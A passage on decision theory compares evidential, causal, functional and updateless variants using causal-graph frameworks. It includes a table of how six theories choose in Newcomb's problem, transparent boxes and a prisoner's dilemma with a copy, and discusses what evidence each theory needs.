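The policy-based evidential agent skips the doctor because she already knows that she would not pet a kitten, and she takes this as a sign that she is healthy. CDT doesn't split into action-based and policy-based versions, because a causal agent never treats her own future acts as evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on her whole policy gives the same forecast for her next observation as intervening on her next act.

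Everitt and colleagues also found that the causal agent's choices depend on whether the modeller puts uncertainty into the hidden state or treats it as chance in how the environment responds. Both descriptions can give the same probabilities for everything the agent sees and does, so the evidential agents choose the same way under either, but the causal agent may not. If the modeller treats all the uncertainty as chance, only one hidden state remains, and the causal agent makes the same choices as the evidential agent who considers only her next act. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for where the uncertainty belongs. Their framework also cannot represent the logical link between two copies of a program, since that link is not causal.

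*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* supplies that link. It defines FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent intervenes on her decision rule instead of her act, and the arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. Varying the two features separately gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
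| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that updates on observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Of the causal theories, updateless CDT is the closest to FDT and differs from it only in the case against the copy. The version of FDT that updates on observations resembles Spohn's theory, because in its graph the arrow between decision rule and act runs backwards, from the act to the rule. It agrees with EDT on every case in the table but disagrees on XOR blackmail.

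The theories also need different evidence. An evidential agent can learn her probabilities by watching similar agents choose. A causal agent needs an experiment in which an outsider assigns acts at random and no predictor foresees the assignment. For updateless CDT, the outsider would assign decision rules instead. An FDT agent needs to know how the world would differ if every instance of a program gave another output, and nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment would show this. Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it uses only correlations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases like the smoking version of the gum problem, which some philosophers think are not well defined.
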